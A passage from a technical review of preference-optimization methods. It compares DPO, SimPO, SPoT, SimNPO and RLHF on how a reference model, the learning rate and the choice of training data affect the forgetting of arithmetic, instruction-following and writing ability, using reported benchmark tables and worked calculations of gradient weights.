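R-DPO and DPO also differ by 6 points on GSM8K with Llama-3-Instruct, although both use the same reference model. Changing the length term shifted the score by about as much as the gap between DPO and SimPO on Mistral-Instruct. Scores vary widely among reference-free methods too. On Mistral-Base, ORPO raised the score to 42.2 and RRHF lowered it to 4.8, although both include an SFT term.

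How much a method improves chat seems to matter more, at least on some models. Among the nine methods Meng and colleagues tried on Llama-3-Instruct, those with higher AlpacaEval 2 scores generally lost more on GSM8K, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The four methods that lost least all include an SFT term, which could both slow the change in chat style and preserve arithmetic, so the correlation may not reflect a direct trade-off. On Mistral-Base the correlation was only 0.25.

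SimPO scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings, but it fell behind on GSM8K in only two of them and was level with DPO in the other two. Its larger chat gain therefore doesn't explain the lower GSM8K scores either.

### The learning rate

After Meng and colleagues released their Llama 3 models, users reported poor results on GSM8K and MMLU. In response, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at three learning rates and tested the results with ZeroEval, an evaluation suite that gives the model no solved examples. They later ran similar tests on Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, this time with a DPO model for comparison:

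| Starting model | Training | Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | – | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SimPO | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SimPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SimPO | 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | None | – | 51.1 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | DPO | Not given | 67.8 | 88.5 | 72.2 |
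| Gemma-2-9B-it | SimPO | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.7 | 88.3 | 72.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | SimPO | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.4 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | SimPO | 10⁻⁶ | 71.0 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

On Llama 3, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised the chat score by almost 19 points and lowered GSM8K by only 1.5, which could be noise. Doubling the rate raised the chat score by another 9 points but lowered GSM8K by nearly 20. The drop in GSM8K is far from proportional to the learning rate. These results show that SimPO can train this model without a large loss of arithmetic ability, though three learning rates are too few to locate where the drop begins.

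The original comparison did not favour a lower learning rate, because Meng and colleagues tuned every method for its best performance and their main benchmarks were all chat tests. For SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct they chose 10⁻⁶, the highest rate in their search, which was later found to reduce arithmetic scores sharply. A developer who cared about arithmetic could have chosen half that rate and given up some chat quality.

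This also complicates the two settings where SimPO did worse than DPO. SimPO's learning rates in those settings were 5 × 10⁻⁷ for Mistral-Instruct and 6 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama-3-Base. The paper lists the rates searched for DPO but not the ones selected. The two methods may therefore have trained at different rates, which may explain part of the gap between their scores.

The Llama 3 test included no DPO models, so it can't show whether DPO tolerates a higher learning rate. The Gemma 2 results show that the rate alone doesn't determine how much reasoning scores fall. At 10⁻⁶, SimPO did not change Gemma's GSM8K score, while raising its AlpacaEval 2 score by 20 points. DPO didn't harm Gemma's arithmetic either.

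Meng and colleagues built the Gemma pairs the same way as the later Llama 3 ones, with the same reward model. They suggest that the outcomes differ because of some underlying property of the two models, but do not identify it. A model can therefore improve greatly at chat without getting worse at arithmetic, and SimPO does not necessarily cause forgetting even at a high learning rate.

### A second test on Llama 3

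Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct again with DPO and SimPO on pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts. They used the same ZeroEval suite but covered more kinds of reasoning. CRUXEval asks what short Python programs do, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles in which the model has to combine a list of clues. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of part of MMLU:

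| Benchmark | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 51.2 | 56.6 |
| MATH | 6.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| CRUXEval | 38.8 | 32.3 | 32.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 10.9 | 7.2 | 3.3 |
| MMLU-Redux | 62.4 | 58.1 | 54.6 |

The SimPO result on GSM8K is close to the 57.4 that Meng and colleagues found at their highest learning rate. SimPO kept 5 points more than DPO when the two were measured together. SimPO did worse on ZebraLogic, where it lost 70% of the original score and DPO lost about a third, though neither model had solved many puzzles to begin with. The methods were level on CRUXEval, and the MATH scores were too low from the start for a useful comparison.

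"Reasoning" is therefore too broad a term for what either method keeps or loses. If the reference model protected a general ability to work through problems step by step, DPO should have scored higher than SimPO on arithmetic and code as well as on logic puzzles.

Jang and colleagues also tested AlphaDPO, which uses a reference model, and their own method, IRPO, which does not. IRPO takes its margin for each pair from a separate network trained to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. AlphaDPO's score on MMLU-Redux fell to 37.0, while IRPO's fell only to 60.1. IRPO also scored slightly higher on GSM8K (54.6 against 53.2). AlphaDPO uses its reference model differently from DPO, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of having a reference model. But it is another case in which having one does not predict which method preserves more.

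Like the original experiments, these tuned each method for chat, so they compare settings a developer might choose for a chatbot. A developer trying to preserve the model's reasoning would want to know how much each method lowers reasoning scores for a given gain in chat quality.

### Lost ability or changed answers

A lower GSM8K score can come from three quite different changes. The model may make more mistakes in its steps, it may skip the steps, or it may reach the right answer in a form that the grading program can't read. To see how easily these can be confused, write c for the share of answers that contain a reasoning chain, a for the accuracy of answers with a chain and b for the accuracy of those without one:

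score = c · a + (1 − c) · b

Suppose Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves 80% of problems when it writes a chain of reasoning and 20% when it doesn't. Its original score of 78.5 would then mean that it writes a chain 97.5% of the time. If that share fell to 62%, the score would drop to 57.4, the result after SimPO at the highest learning rate, even if the chains were as accurate as before. The score would drop by the same amount if the final answer could not be read in 27% of otherwise unchanged solutions.

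Those accuracies are invented, but the final scores from Meng and colleagues and Jang and colleagues are ambiguous in the same way. Neither group reports how often the models wrote out their steps or how many answers the grading program failed to read. *CantoneseLLM v2* counted missing reasoning, as described earlier. The same count before and after DPO and SimPO would show whether the models had stopped writing out their reasoning or still wrote it out but used it less well.

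Meng and colleagues suggest that a mismatch in chat templates may have contributed to the drops in score. A chat template is the fixed markup that separates the user's message from the model's answer. Preference training changes the model's behaviour on prompts with that markup, but a benchmark may use a different layout. A model that has become more sensitive to layout can then score lower without losing its ability to do arithmetic. If DPO and SimPO affect that sensitivity differently, the test layout can also change which method scores higher.

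In their own results, the size of the drop depends heavily on the test. The Llama 3 SimPO model that scored 53.7 on AlpacaEval 2 was tested on MMLU in two ways. With five solved examples, it scored 66.5, half a point below the starting model. In ZeroEval, which gives no examples, it scored 54.9, almost 7 points below. The model apparently kept most of its knowledge, and the examples helped it use that knowledge.

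GSM8K scores fell in both tests, by 13 points with examples in the prompt and 21 without. A problem specific to one prompt layout cannot explain both drops, so SimPO probably did some damage to this model's ability to solve arithmetic problems. But the drops differ by 8 points, which is more than either gap between DPO and SimPO in the 2024 table, so a ranking of the two methods may depend on the test as well as the training.

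KTO raised Mistral-Base's score from 28.1 to 38.5 after one pass over general preference data. The data may have included some useful reasoning, but the gain seems more likely to come from a change in how the model set out its answers than from a large improvement in arithmetic. If so, the SFT score of 28.1 understated what the model could already do, and the drops below it may also be partly due to how the answers were set out.

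Meng and colleagues also suggest that GSM8K scores may have fallen because training failed to make the chosen answers more likely, as earlier work observed with maths pairs that differed by a single token. But their own pairs came from UltraFeedback and covered many kinds of prompts, and in the Baichuan2 experiments the best maths scores coincided with a fall in the chosen answers' likelihood. These results don't establish a link between this effect and the GSM8K losses.

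### Models fine-tuned on reasoning chains

The experiments so far provide only indirect evidence for the claim about SimPO, which concerns reasoning chains learned in SFT. SFT for the two Base models used UltraChat, a dataset of general conversations, so much of the models' arithmetic ability probably came from pretraining. The Instruct models had gone through longer training whose details are not fully public.

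A direct test would apply DPO and SimPO to a model fine-tuned on reasoning chains, using preference pairs that contain no chains and several learning rates. It would then measure how often each resulting model still wrote a correct chain. The two closest studies both began with models trained on worked reasoning, but neither ran this test.

*Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO and SimPO on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long worked solutions from its much larger R1. The model often generates thousands of tokens on an easy problem, and the study aimed to shorten its chains of thought without losing accuracy.

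Hong and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each of 1,389 problems from the MATH training set and kept the 988 problems that the model had solved every time. The shortest solution became the chosen answer and the longest became the rejected one. Each method then trained for 50 updates of eight pairs, or 400 pairs in all. The table shows accuracy and average answer length on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

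| Training | Learning rate | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.2 | 4,223 | 91.8 | 1,677 |
| Further SFT | 10⁻⁵ | 91.0 | 3,844 | 89.4 | 805 |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 92.0 | 2,823 | 92.8 | 1,059 |
| SimPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 91.8 | 3,750 | 92.9 | 1,687 |
| ORPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 91.2 | 3,137 | 91.4 | 988 |
| LCPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 91.4 | 2,033 | 93.0 | 796 |

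Neither DPO nor SimPO caused a measurable loss of accuracy. On MATH-500, the DPO model solved one problem fewer than the original and the SimPO model two fewer. After SimPO, the average GSM8K answer was almost exactly as long as before, so the model had evidently not stopped writing its reasoning. DPO shortened the reasoning chains by more than a third, as the preference pairs encouraged.

This is weak evidence that SimPO is safe, because SimPO trained at a tenth of DPO's learning rate. With AdamW as the optimiser, that probably meant much smaller updates, so SimPO may have kept the chains only because it barely changed the model. The run was also very short. Meng and colleagues trained on well over a hundred times as many pairs, in roughly 500 updates of 128 pairs each.

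The data also made forgetting unlikely. Both answers in every pair were correct solutions with worked steps, so the chosen answers reinforced the habit of reasoning at length. The test prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step, which would lead the model to write out its reasoning even if it had become less likely to do so unprompted.

Two other losses in the table, ORPO and LCPO, provide a check on the learning rate because they have no reference model but were trained at the same rate as DPO. LCPO, which Hong and colleagues propose, compares the odds of the two answers, based on their average log probability per token. It halved the length of the chains, and the model solved only four fewer problems on MATH-500. A reference model was evidently not necessary to preserve accuracy at that rate, at least when training on 400 pairs of correct solutions.

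Results on the harder tests were less consistent. After LCPO, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination fell from 51.5 to 48.8, while accuracy on Minerva-Math, another set of difficult problems, rose from 36.8 to 39.0. Hong and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each examination problem, which reduces sampling noise, but the result still depends on only 30 problems.

Hong and colleagues also tested DAST, another team's version of the same 7-billion-parameter model, trained with SimPO on 20,600 samples, about 26 times as many as in the short comparison. Across six maths benchmarks, its accuracy was between 0.3 and 1.5 points below the original model's. Its answers became shorter on GSM8K and MATH-500 but longer on three harder sets, including the invitational examination.

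DAST is stronger evidence than the 50-step run for the claim that SimPO can leave a trained reasoning habit in place. Its preference data ranked answers partly by length but allowed longer answers on problems the model found difficult, which may explain why the reasoning chains grew on hard problems. No DPO version was trained on the same data, so we can't tell from the small losses whether a reference model would have reduced them further.

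*Sequent-Prover* tests DPO after SFT on reasoning traces, but none of the nine model checkpoints in its main evaluation used SimPO. Its models use a solver's feedback to correct their formal reasoning before they answer. The SFT traces reached the right answer with real support from the solver. Each DPO pair used one of these as the chosen trace and rejected a trace that had failed or had only weak formal support. The frozen SFT model served as the reference.

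The evaluation covered 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts at each. The table gives the average accuracy of a single attempt and the share of problems that a model solved in all four:

| Model size | One attempt, SFT | One attempt, DPO | All four attempts, SFT | All four attempts, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 96.0% | 97.0% | 89.2% | 91.7% |
| 9 billion | 97.2% | 97.7% | 92.3% | 93.4% |
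| 27 billion | 98.9% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 98.6% |

DPO improved on the SFT model at every size. At 27 billion parameters, SFT had lowered the share of problems that the model solved every time from 97.7% to 97.1%, and DPO raised it above 97.7%.

Another result comes close to measuring forgetting problem by problem. The 4-billion-parameter SFT model solved 7,221 problems at least once in four attempts. After DPO, the model failed all four attempts on only eight of these, and it solved 25 problems that the SFT model had not. Because answers are sampled at random, some of the eight failures may be due to chance. DPO therefore caused almost no complete loss of ability on these problems, though the count does not show which problems the model still solves but less often.

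The preference pairs probably explain much of this result. They contained the same kind of reasoning that the model had learned in SFT, and the chosen trace was always the better-supported one. DPO therefore trained that skill further, whereas the chat pairs used on Llama 3 did little to train it directly. Testing whether the reference model also helped would require training a second model on the same traces with a loss that omits the reference model.

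## Experiments that isolate the effect of the reference

An ordinary comparison of DPO with SimPO changes the reference model, the length normalisation and the margin together. A cleaner test would keep the training data fixed and change only whether the loss compares the policy with its starting point. *Surgical Post-Training* (Lin and Han, 2026) came close to such a test, but it compared DPO with SFT rather than with SimPO.

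### The same answers under different losses

Lin and Han gave Qwen3-8B a set of maths problems and kept the answers it got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected each answer, changing as little as possible and keeping Qwen's style. Lin and Han discarded corrections that were still wrong or changed too much of the text, which left about 4,000 pairs. In each pair, the correction was the chosen answer and Qwen's original attempt was the rejected one.

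They first trained the model on the corrected answers with ordinary SFT, which they call SFT+. They also trained it on the pairs with DPO. Their most useful comparison is a third loss, Reward-SFT, which uses only the corrected answers but scores them against the reference model:

L = −log σ( β · log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) )

SFT+ and Reward-SFT train on identical text, so neither the data nor the rejected answers can explain a difference between them. The table also includes two versions of SPoT, the method that Lin and Han propose. The maths score is an average over six benchmarks, and Connect4 asks the model to find winning moves in the board game:

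| Training | Reference in the loss | Rejected answers | Maths | Connect4 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 46.8 | 10.9 | 83.0 |
| SFT+ | No | No | 50.5 | 14.1 | 80.0 |
| Reward-SFT | Yes | No | 45.3 | 35.2 | 83.7 |
| DPO | Yes | Yes | 46.9 | 31.8 | 84.7 |
| SPoT-BCE | Yes | Yes | 51.5 | 31.1 | 85.8 |
| SPoT-BCO | Yes | Yes | 52.1 | 36.0 | 84.8 |

SFT+ lowered accuracy on IFEval, which tests instruction following, by 3 points, while Reward-SFT and DPO did not lower it. Repeated sampling from the same trained SFT+ model changed its score by only about 0.6 points, so sampling noise does not explain the drop. Another training run could still give a different result.

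However, the two losses that preserved IFEval scores barely improved the model's maths, while SFT+ raised the maths average by 3.7 points. On IFEval and maths, the Reward-SFT model is hardly distinguishable from a model with no further training. Its Connect4 score more than tripled, so training did change it, but Lin and Han did not compare SFT+ and Reward-SFT at an equal gain in maths.

### What the elastic tether does

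Lin and Han explain the result through the gradient. For Reward-SFT it is

∇L = −β · [ 1 − σ(r) ] · ∇log π(y_w | x)

where r is the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio of the corrected answer. They call the factor in brackets the "elastic tether". It starts at 0.5 and approaches zero as the answer becomes more likely than it was under the reference model. In SFT, the corresponding factor is always 1.

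Like the gradient weight in DPO, the factor only makes the push weaker. It never becomes negative, so it doesn't pull the model back towards the reference. Lin and Han's description of it as an "automatic, sample-wise early stopping mechanism" is therefore more accurate than their word "tether", which suggests such a pull.

The stop can come very early. The corrected answers had an average perplexity of about 1.6 under the starting model, or roughly −0.47 nats per token, so a 1,000-token answer starts at about −470 nats. With β at 0.1, a rise of 30 nats reduces the factor to 0.05, which requires the average token to become only 3% more likely. This may be why Reward-SFT did not improve the maths scores. Lin and Han instead blame a "pull-up" effect, in which training on a corrected answer also makes the very similar wrong answer more likely. But they observed the same effect with SFT+, which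 did improve the maths scores.

They also overstate the contrast with SFT when they describe its pressure on the model as uniform. The factor stays at 1, but the gradient it multiplies shrinks as the model learns. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of this gradient, measured on the scores from which the model computes token probabilities, as 2(1 − q), where q is the probability of the target token. The size is 1 when q is 0.5 and 0.02 when q is 0.99, so SFT's pressure does weaken, but only as individual tokens become nearly certain.

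If early stopping explains the result, SFT with fewer or smaller updates might also preserve IFEval accuracy. Lin and Han report no such run. They trained SFT+ at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the rate for SPoT, and do not give separate rates for DPO and Reward-SFT. IFEval accuracy fell steadily during SFT+ training, so an earlier checkpoint would have kept more of it, though probably with a smaller gain in maths. The missing control would compare SFT+ checkpoints from several learning rates with Reward-SFT models of equal maths ability.

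The SPoT results partly answer this objection, because both versions learned more maths than SFT+ and still improved on IFEval. SPoT-BCE trains the model to raise the chosen answer's log-ratio above zero and lower the rejected answer's below zero, with a separate term for each:

L = −log σ( r(x, y_w) ) − log σ( −r(x, y_l) )

SPoT-BCE uses the reference model more strictly than DPO does. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, log-ratios of +15 and −15 gave the same DPO loss as −5 and −35. Under SPoT-BCE the losses are 0.40 and 1.00, so making both answers less likely no longer gives an equally low loss. SPoT-BCO moves the dividing line from zero to a running average of the rewards, which lets the chosen answer's log-ratio rise further before its gradient fades. It gained slightly more in maths than SPoT-BCE and scored a point lower on IFEval, as expected if the later fade allows more drift.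 But both methods also use rejected answers and a lower learning rate than SFT+, so the reference model may not be the only reason for their better results.

Results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are similar, but Lin and Han did not report DPO or Reward-SFT for this model. SFT+ lowered IFEval accuracy from 73.6 to 68.6, while SPoT-BCO kept it at 73.2. The two methods' learning rates again differed by a factor of five.

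Two further results on Qwen3-8B show that neither a reference model nor a variable weight is enough to prevent a drop in IFEval. Combining DPO with an ordinary SFT term lowered IFEval to 81.5, although the DPO part still contained the reference. DFT, a reference-free method that multiplies each token's SFT loss by that token's current probability, lowered it to 79.5. However, DFT's multiplier grows as the model learns a token, so this result provides little evidence about a weight that shrinks as the model learns.

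### Whether the stop needs a reference

Without the reference model, Reward-SFT would no longer stop early. The implicit reward of the 1,000-token answer would start at 0.1 × −470, or −47, and the factor would stay close to 1 until the answer's log probability rose to within a few tens of nats of zero. Averaging the log probability over tokens, as SimPO does, would not help much, because with β at 2 the factor would start at 0.72 and could never fall below 0.5.

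SimPO's weight can still fade because its loss compares two answers. Lin and Han's experiment therefore shows that, under their settings, a loss whose weight fades works better than one whose weight does not. It cannot show whether fading relative to the SFT model preserves more than fading at SimPO's fixed margin.

Lin and Han trained on worked maths solutions and tested whether the model still followed instructions. Testing the claim about reasoning chains would instead require training on general preference data and checking whether the model still produces them.

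### On-policy data and KL divergence

In two studies from 2025, researchers attributed reduced forgetting to the training data rather than the loss. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's earlier abilities than SFT did, for similar performance on a new task. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, measured on the new task. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, and they traced the difference to its on-policy data rather than to the KL penalty that developers often add.

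On-policy data can keep the divergence low without a penalty. Suppose a model can solve a problem by method A, which it uses 30% of the time, or by method B, which it uses 0.1% of the time. The rest of its answers are wrong. A policy that always uses A has a KL divergence of log(1 / 0.3), or 1.2 nats, from the starting model, while one that always uses B has a divergence of 6.9 nats. Both solve the problem every time. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers samples A about 300 times as often as B, so it will probably reinforce A. SFT on someone else's solutions will teach B if those solutions use B.

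Lin and Han present the two studies as evidence that KL divergence fails to prevent forgetting, and their own results as evidence against that view. This confuses measuring KL divergence with penalizing it during training. *RL's Razor* finds that low KL divergence is associated with less forgetting, while *Retaining by Doing* finds that an explicit KL penalty does not explain why models forget less in reinforcement learning. Both findings are compatible with Reward-SFT preserving IFEval performance, since a loss that stops early should also leave the policy closer to its starting point. Lin and Han did not measure KL divergence, so their experiment does not test this explanation.

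In the settings that Shenfeld and colleagues studied in *RL's Razor*, KL divergence on the new task was informative about the loss of other abilities. This qualifies the earlier point that a low average divergence can hide the complete loss of one skill, though that remains possible in principle.

Lin and Han's results suggest that both the data and the loss affect how much IFEval falls. With ordinary SFT, Qwen3-8B lost 3.4 points when trained on Gemini's solutions, 3.0 on the corrected answers and 1.5 on correct answers Qwen had written itself. The drop was smaller when the data was closer to the model's own output. When they trained with SPoT-BCO on 2,000 of Gemini's solutions, IFEval fell by only 0.4 points. That run also used less data and a lower learning rate, so the loss is not the only difference.

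On-policy reinforcement learning did not completely prevent forgetting either. Lin and Han trained Qwen3-8B with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and reinforces the better ones. Its scores on three maths competitions rose by 9 to 14 points, but its IFEval score fell by 1.8 points and its Connect4 score by 3.2. The listed training time includes more than two hours for computing reference log probabilities, so this run probably had a KL penalty as well.

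DPO and SimPO normally train on fixed pairs of answers. Even if the model being trained wrote both answers, they gradually become less representative of what it would write. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, Llama-3-Instruct trained on pairs of its own answers and still lost about 18 points on GSM8K with either method. Starting with on-policy data therefore does not reliably prevent forgetting, and it does not explain why one loss would cause more forgetting than the other.

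### Expressed values after DPO and SimPO

*Value Drifts* compares DPO with SimPO on the same preference pairs, although it measures opinions rather than abilities. The researchers asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, including immigration and the death penalty, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers measured the shift in a stance as the change in its average probability over training.

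Ordinary preference datasets gave little reason for such shifts, because the chosen and rejected answers usually took similar positions. The researchers therefore used another model to write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one set of runs the supporting answer was always the chosen one, and in another the opposing answer was. The table averages the reported change in the chosen stance's probability over the 11 topics. All the models had previously gone through SFT on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots:

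| Model | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3-3B | Oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | Support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

These averages exclude the models fine-tuned on another dataset, Alpaca, because the paper reports identical shifts for these Llama and Qwen models, which is presumably a mistake.

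DPO, which uses a reference model, shifted the chosen stance much more than SimPO did. When the chosen answers opposed the topic, SimPO hardly changed the models' opposition. If removing the reference model were enough to make a policy drift more, SimPO should have produced the larger shift.

*Value Drifts* attributes SimPO's smaller shifts to its fixed margin, beyond which training has little further effect. This describes the loss correctly, but it is a weak explanation of the result. If the margin limited the shifts, a larger margin should have allowed larger ones, but the researchers found that changing the margin, γ, made little difference. They took this as a sign that the small shifts come from the structure of the loss. It could equally mean that training never moved the policy far enough for the margin to matter.

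The difference in learning rates is a simpler explanation: DPO trained at 10⁻⁵ and SimPO at 5 × 10⁻⁷, a twentieth of that. Based on the losses alone, we would expect the opposite ranking for many pairs. With the study's settings (β at 0.1 for DPO, and β at 2 and γ at 0.5 for SimPO), if the SFT model assigns equal probability to two 200-token answers, a 50-nat shift towards the chosen one reduces DPO's weight to 0.007 but SimPO's only to 0.5, so SimPO's loss would keep widening the gap between the answers long after DPO's had nearly stopped.

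On UltraFeedback, one of the ordinary preference datasets, SimPO moved some stances further than DPO did, despite its lower learning rate. Support rose by 0.18 on immigration and 0.27 on climate action after SimPO, compared with 0.02 and 0.01 after DPO. DPO raised opposition by 0.10 on both topics. So even the finding that SimPO shifts expressed values less depends on the data. SimPO need not change a model much at the low learning rate its developers recommend, and that result does carry over to reasoning.

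### Unlearning with and without a reference

Researchers have also removed the reference model from a loss designed for unlearning, the deliberate removal of particular knowledge from a model. The simplest method, gradient ascent, lowers the probability of the text to be forgotten and never eases off, which can wreck the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts DPO to the task by treating this text as a rejected answer with no chosen one. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

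2σ( β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) )

This weight starts at 1 and falls as the text becomes less likely than under the reference model. With β at 0.1, it is about 0.09 when the text's log-probability is 30 nats below its value under the reference model.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, argue that the reference model misdirects this process. At the start of training, every text has a weight of 1, whether the model knows it by heart or barely remembers it, so the first updates are much like gradient ascent. The loss then keeps lowering the probability of texts that were already unlikely. Their alternative, SimNPO, borrows SimPO's average log probability and uses the weight

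(2 / |y|) · σ( β · log π(y | x) / |y| )

With β = 2, and leaving out the division by length, this weight is 0.90 for a memorised text with a log-probability of −0.1 nats per token and 0.04 for an unlikely text at −2 nats per token. The loss fades as the text becomes improbable in absolute terms, whatever its initial probability.

Fan and colleagues tested how much other knowledge survived on TOFU, which has models forget facts about invented authors, and on MUSE, which uses news articles and books. All the methods except plain gradient ascent also trained on text that the model was supposed to retain:

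| Method | TOFU, general utility | MUSE News, retained knowledge | MUSE Books, retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.62 | 54.3 | 67.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retained text | 0.56 | 28.2 | 0.1 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 37.6 | 23.7 |
| SimNPO | 0.58 | 39.7 | 48.3 |

The fading weight clearly helped on MUSE, but it did not have to come from a reference model. SimNPO preserved at least as much performance as NPO on all three tests, and about twice as much on the books test. On TOFU, nearly all the benefit came from the retained text, since adding it to gradient ascent recovered most of the original score.

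Singh and colleagues later obtained less favourable results for SimNPO. They used each method to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget 100 facts about little-known historical events, then used an automated judge to compare its answers to general prompts with those of the original model. NPO scored 0.27 and SimNPO 0.10, where 0.5 means equal quality. SimNPO's text had also become extremely repetitive, as measured by word variety, and SimNPO was less effective at removing the target facts. However, the SimNPO model correctly answered more questions about related facts than the NPO model (50.4% against 44.8%), and their MMLU scores were almost identical, about 2 points below the original model's.

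The damage did not recur on a second benchmark. When Phi-3 Mini was trained to forget 10 well-known people, SimNPO scored 0.47 against the original model and NPO scored 0.48. Singh and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the weight of the retained text for each method, which makes poor tuning a less likely explanation for the failure on Llama. However, they were comparing these methods with one of their own. Their results show that a reference-free loss can leave a model writing far worse than it did originally, but not that this happens consistently.

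Only part of this applies to SimPO. In unlearning, the policy should move away from the reference model, whereas in DPO it should stay close. SimNPO's forgetting term also lowers the probability of some text without a better answer to favour, while SimPO always has a chosen answer. The retained text gives SimNPO a protection that SimPO lacks. The behaviour of the weight does carry over, in that it can fade without a reference model and limit the damage. The MMLU scores are also a warning, because they barely changed when SimNPO's writing collapsed. Singh and colleagues point out that MMLU only compares the model's preferences among fixed options, so a model can do well on it after losing the ability to write fluently.

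### Online training without a reference

A reference model helps most clearly in online training, where the policy keeps generating new answers and a reward model scores them. Çağatan and Akgün trained the Pythia models described earlier this way. With an entropy bonus, the models over-optimised at learning rates that worked well with a KL penalty.

The results for the 1-billion-parameter model depended heavily on the learning rate. The SFT model's summaries beat human-written ones in 30% to 35% of comparisons, and well-tuned training with a KL penalty raised this to between 50% and 55%. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, training with the entropy bonus also did reasonably well, but so did training with the bonus set to zero, which won about 50%. A low learning rate was therefore enough to get most of the improvement without either kind of regularisation.

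Without a KL penalty, no run of the 2.8-billion-parameter model beat the SFT model, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸. With the penalty, the same model trained well at 10⁻⁶, a rate 20 times higher, for the same number of updates.

Çağatan and Akgün also tracked KL divergence from the SFT model during training. It grew almost linearly without a penalty, but with a well-tuned one it rose at first and then grew very slowly. The 1-billion-parameter and 2.8-billion-parameter models ended their reference-free runs at nearly the same divergence, but only the 2.8-billion-parameter model had collapsed. The same amount of drift can therefore badly damage one model without harming another, which limits the use of KL divergence as a general safety threshold. The penalty also needed careful tuning, since a run with a different KL coefficient over-optimised despite having a reference model.

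These experiments are more informative about RLHF than about DPO, because DPO's reference model scores only the answers in the fixed pairs. The advantage of the KL penalty over the entropy bonus therefore doesn't measure how much DPO gains by keeping its reference.

The difference in data matters just as much for SimPO. In online training, a policy can generate an answer that the reward model overrates, get a high score for it and then produce it more often. Ordinary SimPO training never scores new answers, so this loop cannot start, and making only one pass over the pairs limits the number of updates. Running SimPO in repeated rounds, with new pairs sampled from the latest policy and ranked by a reward model, would bring back part of the loop and make the online results a much more relevant warning.

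## Other ways to limit forgetting

DPO's frozen reference model is one of several ways to protect what a model learned in SFT. Developers can also keep training on answers they want the model to preserve, or change which model serves as the reference. Some of these methods work with SimPO too.

### An SFT loss on the chosen answers

The simplest addition is an ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer in each pair. Meng and colleagues added one to SimPO, which makes the loss

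L = −log σ(βg − γ) − λ · log π(y_w | x)

where g is the gap between the two answers' average log probabilities and λ sets the strength of the SFT loss. The first term has the same value whether the averages are −0.5 and −1.0 nats per token or −3.5 and −4.0. For a chosen answer of 100 tokens, the second term is 50λ in the first case and 350λ in the second, so making both answers less likely no longer costs nothing.

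On Llama-3-Instruct, adding the SFT loss to SimPO raised the GSM8K score after training from 55.7 to 64.1. The model had scored 68.7 before preference training, so the SFT loss prevented about two-thirds of the drop. It also lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7 to 41.4, which removed almost half of SimPO's gain in chat quality.

On this model, lowering the learning rate seems to be a better tradeoff than adding an SFT loss. With half the learning rate and no SFT loss, SimPO had a higher AlpacaEval 2 score (44.6) and almost no drop in its GSM8K score, although the prompts in that GSM8K test included no solved examples, while those in the test above included five.

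When the chosen answers come from the model itself, as they did here, the SFT loss resembles a KL penalty. For answers sampled from the starting model π_ref, the average loss is

E[ −log π(y | x) ] = KL( π_ref(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) + H

where H is the entropy of the starting model's answers, a constant. This divergence weights each answer by the starting model's probability, while the RLHF penalty weights it by the policy's. The difference matters for forgetting. In the earlier example, the starting model writes a reasoning chain with probability 0.9 and a bare answer with probability 0.1. If the policy's probability for the chain falls to 0.01, the RLHF divergence is 2.2 nats and this one is 3.8. As the probability approaches zero, the RLHF divergence levels off at 2.3 nats, but this one grows without limit.

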